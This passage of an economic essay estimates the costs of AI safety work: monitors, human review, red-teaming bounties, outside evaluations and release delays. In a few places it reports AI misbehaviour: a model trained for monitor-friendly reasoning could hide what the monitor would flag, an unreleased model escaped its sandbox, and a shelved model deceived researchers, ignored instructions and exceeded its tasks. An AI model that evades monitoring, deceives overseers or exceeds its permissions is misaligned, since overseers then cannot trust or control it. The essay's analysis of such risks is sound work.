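The tax could be far higher than the cost of a probe. Suppose a small model costs half as much per token as a large one but has to write three times as many tokens. It would use 1.5 times the compute, so the invented lab's serving bill would rise by $1 billion a year, about twice the cost of the expensive classifier. The real tax depends on the models and the task. OpenAI didn't account for the time users would wait for the longer reasoning. It trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

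The lab also has to run the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors that reasoned for longer were generally more accurate, and the extra compute helped more when the monitors could see the model's chain of thought. A lab could therefore spend more on the model it sells, to make its reasoning readable, or on the monitor that reads that reasoning.

Asking follow-up questions may be cheaper. After the model answers, the lab can ask whether it used a hint or did anything suspicious, and monitor the reasoning it writes in response. This made models easier to monitor in OpenAI's early tests, especially models that had reasoned only briefly. The lab pays for the extra tokens only when it decides to look more closely, much as a cascade runs its second stage only on suspicious exchanges.

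A lab might also train a model to reason more readably. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a post-training objective for this, which would move the cost from every query to every training run. But a model trained to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor may learn to leave out whatever the monitor would flag. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on chains of thought, and plans to report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models. Avoiding this pressure adds nothing to inference costs, but it may mean giving up training methods that would have made the model more capable or its reasoning shorter and cheaper.

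## Human review and testing

Probes and cascades have made it cheap to find suspicious messages, but a person may still have to decide how to respond to the senders. People also rate the answers used to train models, and they test new systems before release. Labs pay for all of this work by the hour, and the factors that increase the hours differ by task.

| Work | What adds hours |
|---|---|
| Labelling answers for training | New behaviours to teach, new models to train |
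| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | New releases, more dangerous subjects, stronger defences |
| Investigating flagged accounts | More users, more sensitive classifiers, lower thresholds for acting |
| Outside evaluation | New releases, more organisations testing each one |

Only the work of investigating accounts grows directly with traffic, because a lab can't choose how many of its users behave suspiciously. It can choose how many answers to label or how long to test.

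### Labelling answers for training

OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors in 2026 to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, as Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026). Leaked documents show contractors teaching the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. These are partly safety goals, but the work is part of a general effort to improve the product, so it would be hard to say how much of the contractors' pay counts as safety spending.

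Three hundred full-time contractors at $40 an hour would cost about $21 million a year, roughly as much as the hypothetical lab's cheap classifier. Unlike the classifier's cost, the cost of contractors doesn't have to rise with traffic.

This sum depends heavily on wages. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI had earlier paid outsourced workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to help make ChatGPT less toxic, and it describes difficult working conditions. At $2 an hour, the same 300 people would cost about $1 million. Labs can pay this little only for work that many people can do, which doesn't include judging whether an answer would help someone make a virus more dangerous.

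### Red-teaming before release

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the first prototype of its classifiers, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one, and nobody succeeded.

Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid the four who got past all eight a total of $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of the 339 people's time, which is low because nearly all of them were unpaid.

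Testers spent another 1,736 hours on the second-generation system, and the top prize was $35,000. Even if Anthropic had paid them $100 an hour, it would have spent about $174,000, less than 1% of what the cheap classifier costs the invented lab in a year.

However, testing becomes more expensive as the defence improves. Those 1,736 hours produced only one serious jailbreak. Finding ten, which would give a firmer estimate of how often the system fails, would take about 17,000 hours at the same rate, or $1.7 million at $100 an hour. A system twice as hard to break would take twice as long to test. The questions also need replacing from time to time. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight partway through their work.

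The number of hours is also a poor guide to how good the testing was. Testers seeking prizes made 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the prize scheme found some, but needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Some participants may have joined for purposes other than testing, so the researchers counted attempts only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

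#### Letting a model mark the results

Testing safeguards requires judging whether each answer is detailed enough to be dangerous. The public test produced more than 300,000 exchanges. Reading each for one minute would have taken more than 5,000 hours, longer than the attackers spent on them. Anthropic had Claude grade the submitted answers instead by comparing each with one from a model that had no safeguards.

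The automatic grader made few mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all results. People still had to settle the most important cases. Four participants passed all eight questions, and relying on the grader alone would have meant counting four complete failures of the defence. Staff decided that only one of the four had a truly universal jailbreak and that another was borderline, partly because the participant had fed the model pieces of the answer.

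Models can also write the attacks, as they did for the 10,000 prompts Anthropic used to test its first classifiers. This makes it cheap to test each new version, but a team that tests only this way may build a system that is good at stopping just those prompts. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human testing for that reason. They also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

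### The arithmetic of flagged conversations

Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, the refusal rate of Anthropic's second-generation system. If a person reads every flagged exchange, the number of reviewers on duty each day is:

*reviewers = exchanges per day × flag rate × minutes per case ÷ 480*

Reviewing 500,000 flags a day at three minutes each would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 3,100 people on eight-hour days. At a flag rate of 0.38%, the figure Anthropic first reported for its earlier classifiers, the service would need more than 23,000 reviewers.

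The payroll would be larger than that, because reviewers take weekends and holidays off. Covering every day of the year at the lower rate would take about 5,100 full-time staff, who would cost $365 million a year at $40 an hour.

Three minutes is enough for a first look but not for an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, a cluster of Chinese-language accounts seeking help with phishing, and a probable Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption. Investigators have to connect accounts, and some of these groups also used other companies' models, so OpenAI could see only part of what they did. If one flag in a thousand led to 20 hours of investigation, the service would need another 10,000 hours a day, adding 40% to the time spent on first looks.

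A lab can avoid most of this work because a classifier can block a message without anyone reading it. People are needed to check that the classifier is right and to deal with users who may be dangerous, and a lab can do the first of these with a sample. The number of cases it has to read is:

*sample = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²*

Here *p* is the share of flags that are false alarms, and 1.96 is the usual value for 95% confidence. In the worst case, where half the flags are false alarms, measuring that share to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 cases, or 480 hours of reading. The number is almost the same for a million flags as for a hundred million, so reviewing a sample, unlike reviewing every flag, takes barely more time as traffic grows.

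If reviewers read only 2% of a day's flags, any of the other 98% might come from someone planning an attack. To find that person, a lab can rank the flags by how serious they look and read the most serious first. Reading the top 1% would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working eight-hour days, and they would still miss the attacker if the ranking put that person's flag lower.

### Models that decide, and users who appeal

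Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the six months before that. Not all of these bans were for dangerous use. The latest count also includes people who broke the terms of service or signed up from countries where Claude isn't available, and some of the increase may come from a wider definition of what is counted.

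Checking each ban for even three minutes would have taken about 640 people the whole six months. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) attributes detection and enforcement to classifiers built on Claude, and mentions people reviewing Claude's answers during training.

Banned users can appeal, and 398,000 did so in the first half of 2026. Reviewing those appeals at three minutes each would take about 20,000 hours, which is work for 22 people instead of 640, because users have in effect picked out the cases worth a second look. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher, since some wrongly banned users won't have appealed.

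Detection of child sexual abuse material can be largely automated when the task is simple. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the same six months. About 84% came from comparing uploaded images with a database of known ones, which needs little judgement. Only 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking, immediate danger to a child and similar cases, where somebody has to understand the situation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for that period.

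### Why cheaper chips don't help much

If the invented lab replaces its expensive classifier with the cheap one, human review still costs $10 million, but it goes from 2% of the classifier's cost to 50%. If the price of computing then halved and traffic doubled, the classifier would still cost $20 million, while the cost of review would double to $20 million.

Cheaper computing can help indirectly if the lab spends the savings on a better model for sorting the flags. OpenAI trained its Safety Reasoner, a model of this kind, by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. The experts' hours became a training cost, and the model could then apply what it had learned to any number of cases. Experts may still have to check its judgements when a new kind of harm appears.

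### What money can't quickly buy

OpenAI sends conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others to "a small team" that can ban accounts, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* calls it a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Neither gives a headcount, but OpenAI seems to have had far more people rating answers to improve its product than reading threats. The review team may have grown since.

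Reports from users may also wait a long time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in September 2025 in which researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old to report 20 harmful replies from ChatGPT. They got only one answer in two weeks, and it came after seven days. The test was small, and OpenAI may have read reports that it didn't answer, but a week is too long if the user is in danger.

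Hiring faster would also be limited by the number of people with the right training. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and it can't replace them with contractors who have learned a rulebook. The strain on reviewers is another limit. One former reviewer told the Pulitzer Center that the job used to feel like reading people's diaries for a living, and much of what the team reads is disturbing. If a lab rotates its staff or gives them time to recover, each person it pays reviews fewer cases.

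Privacy limits review as well. OpenAI removes personal details before its contractors see a conversation, but the filter can miss some, as Constantin notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Reviewers may also see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about a user, sometimes including roughly where the person lives. Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, read conversations for training only if the user has turned on a setting that allows it. This protects users, but the lab may not learn from the conversations people most want to keep private.

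### When the reviewers saw the warning

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company didn't tell the police. Canadian authorities say that in February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

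In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), said that when the company reviewed the account, its policy was to contact the police only if it saw "credible and imminent planning", which its reviewers hadn't found. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). If each spent an hour on it, this one account took as much time as about 240 three-minute checks.

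The classifier flagged the account and people read what it found, but the rule they were applying led them not to report it to the police. A shortage of reviewers therefore doesn't explain why the police never heard about it. OpenAI has since relaxed the rule so that it can cover users who don't mention a target, a weapon or a date, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders also missed a second account that the user opened after the ban, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

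Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that victims and their families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators wanted to call the police, but the department in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says that public relations played no part in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the company's failure to alert the police.

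OpenAI defended its high threshold by arguing that reporting too many users could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). A lower threshold also brings in more borderline cases, which take reviewers the longest. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). That is about two a day for a service with more than 900 million users. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of those people were dangerous.

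The lawsuits may change how labs think about the cost of human review. Part of the case against OpenAI is that its own staff had read the conversations and recognised the threat. A lab whose staff never read the conversations would be harder to accuse of ignoring a warning, although it might be sued for failing to review them. If lawyers advise labs against human review for this reason, legal risk could discourage labs from paying for it, even where they can easily afford the wages.

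### Problems nobody was looking for

When some users began to lose touch with reality in long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI didn't see how often it was happening. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. More reviewers wouldn't have helped, because reviewers usually see only what a classifier or a complaint has flagged.

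Models can search much more widely than human reviewers. OpenAI has used AI judges to look for misbehaviour by its models across millions of conversations in several languages. The judges quote the evidence for each problem and explain how it affected the user. Some problems were so subtle that users seemed not to have noticed them. If people spent three minutes reading each conversation, one million conversations would take 50,000 hours and cost $2 million at $40 an hour, so no lab would do this by hand every week.

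If a judge finds problems that people can't see, people may also miss its mistakes. A lab can have experts check a sample of the conversations the judge flags, but this doesn't show how many problems it missed. To estimate that, people have to read conversations that the judge considered fine, and nearly all of them will be. If the judge had missed a serious problem in one of every 10,000 of these conversations, reviewers spending three minutes on each conversation would need about 500 hours to find each problem.

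OpenAI is also automating the response to dangerous users. Bot Mutiny describes plans for ChatGPT to give more cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on hurting people. Both can happen within seconds, faster than a person could read the conversation. But ending a conversation doesn't reveal whether the user has a gun, and the user may go to a competitor's chatbot.

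### Evaluation by outsiders

Outside testers examine some AI safety systems before release, although Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these systems are those who make money from them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States attacked versions of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, as did the research organisation FAR.AI. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the British institute tested prototypes of the first generation. Investigations of real users are much harder to open to outsiders, who would have to read private conversations.

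Cunningham and colleagues credit the testers but don't give the cost of their work, so the figures here are a rough estimate. Ten specialists working for four weeks at $150 an hour would cost $240,000. If the hypothetical lab spent the same amount on its own staff to arrange access, answer questions and fix what the testers find, the total would be $480,000, or about 0.1% of its spending on training. If a government institute did the testing, it would pay its own testers, which would halve the lab's cost.

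A lab that releases three models a year and has four organisations test each one would pay about $5.8 million, less than a third of the cost of the cheap classifier.

If the invented lab held back its model for the four weeks of outside testing, it could lose up to $76 million in gross profit, about 160 times the cost of the evaluation. It would avoid this loss if the outsiders could test the model while the lab finished its own tests, but then they might test a different version from the one it releases.

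## Delays and withheld releases

Four weeks of outside testing could cost the hypothetical lab $76 million in lost profit, because its new model isn't on sale during that time. Leike treats time to deployment as a separate tax, and this tax can be large even when a safety measure needs very little computing.

### What a week is worth

The $76 million is an upper limit, because most customers would go on paying for the lab's current model. A closer estimate is:

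*cost of a delay = weeks late × (weekly profit with the new model − weekly profit with the old one) + profit lost from customers who leave*

The invented lab makes about $19 million a week in gross profit. Each week of delay costs it about $1 million if the new model would raise that profit by 5%, and nearly $4 million if it would raise it by 20%. Losing customers can cost more. If 2% of them switch to a rival for a year, the lab loses $20 million, however short the delay was. The cheap classifier costs the same amount per year. A two-week delay just as a rival launches a better model could therefore cost more than a two-month delay with no rival launch.

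The lab also loses some of its lead over competitors, which is harder to measure in dollars. Labs now use their best models to help build the next ones, so delaying one model can delay its successors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the research group METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. At that pace, a lab loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay the year before.

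A lab loses less revenue by delaying a release when it is short of chips. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra model was using so much computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A lab that is already turning customers away won't earn much more by launching another model, unless it can charge more for it or run it on fewer chips.

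### How each type of cost becomes a delay

One-off safety work causes delay when the lab has to finish it before pretraining starts. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half to process 550 billion tokens on 80 chips. Ten trillion tokens would take the same chips nearly four weeks, but 800 chips could do it in under three days. A lab can avoid most of this delay by paying for more chips, but money helps less when the lab is waiting for specialists to agree on what counts as dangerous.

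Safety methods that add compute to each training run make training take longer if the lab can't get more chips. A method that adds 5% to a three-month run makes the model four or five days late. If the method fails and the lab has to repeat part of the run, the delay is much longer.

If a classifier isn't accurate enough when the model is ready, the lab either delays the release or launches anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whose biology classifier was overcautious.

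Review takes time even when it costs little in wages, because some steps can't be done in parallel. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The run would have to wait while staff wrote and checked the documents. Hiring twice as many reviewers wouldn't halve the wait if they all needed the same test results first.

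An unfinished safety measure delays a model only if the lab is unwilling to proceed without it. Some labs have committed in advance to wait. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

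### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The Critical level became a practical problem that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached it for cyberattacks, as well as a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes a pause in frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. The pause covered the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

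OpenAI later said that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this had hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company still sold new models, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market within a month of the announcement.

OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and people expected it to be much better at working without supervision. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1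 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for an improved model. OpenAI's sales were about $1.5 billion a month in late 2025. At that rate, going one month without an improvement worth 5–20% of sales would cost $75 million to $300 million in revenue. Sales have probably grown since, which would raise the figure. But the company had been short of chips only weeks earlier, so it might not have been able to serve many extra customers. Shelving a finished model also wastes any of its training that the lab can't reuse.

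OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI didn't choose every delay. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government had asked the company in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. A staggered release costs less than a full delay because approved customers can start paying at once.

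### Shortened testing

Eighteen months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it faced the opposite criticism, that it was rushing safety tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had previously had several months, and those testing GPT-4 had six. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

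A company has an incentive to shorten testing because each week saved brings forward the extra sales from a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, so if it had tested GPT-5 for six months, the replacement would have been ready before GPT-5 went on sale.

OpenAI has since shown that it will give up a release when the results are bad enough. Its tests may not have become longer, since a three-day test can still stop a launch. The pace of releases suggests that testing is still short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A lab that launched a model every month and tested each one for six months would have about six models waiting at any time. Labs seem to have changed how they respond to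 bad results since 2025, but this protects people only if the tests are thorough enough to find problems.

### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down without a failed test prompting it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that labs need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He announced several steps the company was taking on its own.

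| Step | What Anthropic gives up | When it loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | An earlier start on the next generation | In 2027, if the model comes out later |
| Pause general release of new frontier models until misuse classifiers improve | Sales of any finished model it holds back | As soon as it has such a model |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Help from its best model | With each model that advances the frontier |
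| Move more than 100 technical staff to safety work | Their work on better models | At once |

Anthropic intends to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company says no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, it has also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make theft harder.

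The staff come mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams and include several senior leaders. They join dozens whom the company had already moved indefinitely in recent months, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic's main loss is the improvement they would have made to its products. At an assumed $1 million a year each, paying 100 people for six weeks would cost about $12 million, but Anthropic would pay them whatever they worked on.

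The release pause reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) may have cost Anthropic nothing at first. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and Rojas notes that it didn't withdraw any existing model. The later cost depends on whether Anthropic finishes a better model before it finishes better classifiers.

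#### How much revenue is at stake

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week, according to its securities filing. Suppose sales stay at that level and the pretraining delay makes the next model a full six weeks late.

| Assumption | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| The new model would have raised sales by 5% | $390 million |
| The new model would have raised sales by 20% | $1.6 billion |
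| As above, and 2% of existing sales go to rivals for a year | $2.9 billion |
| Customers pay nothing for six weeks | $7.8 billion |

The last row is an unrealistically high upper bound. In every row, Anthropic would lose less profit than revenue, because it wouldn't have to serve the missing queries. Even so, the revenue loss in the first row is nearly 20 times what the invented lab pays for its cheap classifier in a year. The delay could cost another $200 million if it left 100,000 chips idle for six weeks at $2 per chip per hour, but Anthropic can use spare chips for customers or for the smaller-scale research it is continuing.

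Anthropic was in a good position to bear such a loss, having raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement. Its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. The rise is weak evidence that delay is cheap, because investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But it suggests they didn't expect a six-week delay to do the business lasting damage.

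### Six weeks, or two to three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, the delay uses up almost half of that lead. It uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead over a Chinese lab.

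The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is comparing the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. While the big run waits, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas at a smaller scale, so the run will start with better methods than it would have had in November. If six weeks of research makes training 10% more efficient, a run that would have taken 90 days reaches the same level in about 82, and the model arrives 34 days late instead of 42. Customers would still notice a delay of 34 days. But a lab can also make advances without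 a new pretrained model, by giving an existing one more reinforcement learning, as OpenAI reportedly did for several generations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore arrive almost on schedule even if one model is late.

Some disagreement remains. A postponement of two to three days means the lab makes up about 95% of the lost time, whereas Amodei says, in a footnote that Rojas quotes, that smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of it. The two estimates are compatible if he means the date of the next model. But if he means progress in general, one of them is wrong, and the forecast relies on a model of AI development that nobody can yet check against events.

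Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the pretraining delay, though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. In that case, the group's median estimate is that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait keeps researchers from using each new frontier model, so it recurs much as a per-run cost does, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and leaves them free to use their best tools. The wait is also easier to abandon. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment, and Amodei wants a longer wait written into law.

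Outsiders also can't easily tell how much pretraining time Anthropic gave up by pausing for six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which quotes the announcement, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another counted the transfer of researchers to safety work as a sacrifice in itself. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and sometimes doesn't. The staff transfers are probably better evidence of a sacrifice than the pause, because they take people away from building models whether or not Anthropic would have started the run in November.

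## How competition turns a cost into a decision

No law made Anthropic delay its next model, and labs choose most of their other safety measures for themselves too. As a rough rule, a lab adopts a safety measure when:

*harm avoided + liability avoided + pressure relieved > cost of the measure + profit lost to rivals*

Everything on the left is something the lab itself avoids. Harm includes a stolen model and customers who leave after a scandal, and liability means fines and damages. Pressure can come from employees, investors, governments or the press.

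Suppose the invented lab's cheap classifier prevents misuse that would do $200 million of damage a year, and the lab would bear $15 million of that through lawsuits and lost customers. The classifier costs $20 million, so the lab doesn't adopt it, even though it would prevent ten times as much damage as it costs. If engineers threatened to resign over the decision, and replacing them would cost $10 million, the lab would adopt the classifier. The lab wouldn't adopt the expensive classifier, at $474 million, even if it had to pay for all the damage.

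The left side is often small because the harm from AI falls on third parties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the person depicted suffers the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that safe AI can be profitable if customers or the fear of regulation demand it, but warns that a race can distort the calculation.

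Competition can also increase investment in safety when customers suffer from the failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model. The lab then profits from safety even if nobody holds it liable. In Tsoy's economic model, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The lab may still invest too little, since it collects only part of the benefit in fees. The incentive is much weaker for catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes, because a safeguard such as a classifier for biological weapons mainly protects people who aren't the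 lab's customers.

### Paying alone and paying together

The hypothetical lab charges 30 cents per query and spends 20 cents serving it. If a safety measure adds 10% to the serving cost, the lab has to charge 32 cents, or 6.7% more, to keep the same profit per query.

How many customers a lab loses by raising its price depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity is low if every lab raises its price together, because customers have nowhere cheaper to go, and higher if one lab acts alone, because its customers can switch. The table uses an assumed elasticity of 0.3 for the whole market and two possible values for a single lab.

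| Added serving cost | Price rise | Profit lost if all labs pay (elasticity 0.3) | Profit lost if one lab pays (elasticity 1.1) | Profit lost if one lab pays (elasticity 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | $2 million | $7 million | $20 million |
| 10% | 6.7% | $20 million | $73 million | $200 million |
| 23.7% | 15.8% | $47 million | $174 million | $474 million |

The last column may be the most realistic over a year or more. A company that sets its price to maximise profit has a margin of one divided by the elasticity. The invented lab's margin of a third implies an elasticity of 3, and OpenAI's 30% in late 2025 implies slightly more. A lab with a similar margin but an elasticity of 1.1 could earn more by raising its prices. But labs may be keeping prices low to win customers, in which case their margins are a poor guide to elasticity.

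At an elasticity of 3, the lab loses as much by raising its price as by keeping its price the same and paying for the measure out of profit. Either way, acting alone costs it ten times as much as acting with everyone else.

Tsoy's equations give a smaller ratio. In that model, a company's profit falls when its own costs rise and partly recovers when its rivals' costs rise too. For companies with equal costs and a small cost increase, the equations imply:

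*loss from paying alone ÷ loss from paying together = (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)*

Here *m* is the number of companies, and *γ* measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *γ* is 0.8, paying alone hurts a company 1.7 times as much when there are two companies and 3.7 times as much when there are five. Tsoy applies the model to companies that buy AI from a lab, but labs that compete on price face the same problem.

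The AI market has moved from roughly the first case towards the second. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two companies of equal size to about five.

A fixed cost affects competition differently because it doesn't change what the next query costs. If the invented lab spends $25 million on a change to its training method, its most profitable price stays the same. Raising the price would drive customers away without recovering the money, so the lab loses $25 million whether or not its rivals do the same. A lab that wants to be safer than its rivals without losing market share should therefore prefer measures with fixed costs, if it can afford them and they don't make the model worse.

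#### Small labs

Many small labs can't afford safety measures with high fixed costs. If a second lab spent the same $500 million on training as the invented lab but had only a tenth of its sales, the $25 million training change would take 8.3% of the smaller lab's revenue, compared with 0.8% of the larger one's. The cheap classifier would take 0.7% of revenue at both.

The gap between real labs is wider still. By the earlier estimate, four outside evaluations for each of three models would cost about $5.8 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on inference in 2025 but at least 32% of what Z.ai was spending. Z.ai could release fewer models or use fewer testers, but it couldn't cut each test to a tenth of its size and still learn as much.

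In Tsoy's model, safety investment also grows with the size of the market. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, a company with a market four times as large will find it worth collecting twice as much data. The larger company then has a safer AI model and spends half as much per customer on safety.

### Is a 10% tax prohibitive?

Leike's tentative argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* assumes that every lab has a pretrained model of about equal ability. Customers then have little reason to stay with a lab whose aligned model costs more or does worse at something they care about. Companies that use a model through an API can switch particularly easily, so the lab could lose many of them in the long run.

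OpenRouter is a good place to test how customers respond to price, because it gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, where they can compare prices and switch easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that sell access to the same open-weight model and found a price elasticity of about 1.1. A seller that charged 10% more would lose only about 10% of its usage, even though rivals offered the identical model. Some of that loss may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a seller for the customer partly by price.

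Other estimates are lower. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) puts the elasticity at 0.78 for groups of similar models from one company, or 1.10 under a different assumption about market size. *State of AI* (2026) reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. That figure compares different models, and better models tend to cost more, which hides much of the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues accounted for differences between models, their own estimate rose from 0.55 to about 1.1.

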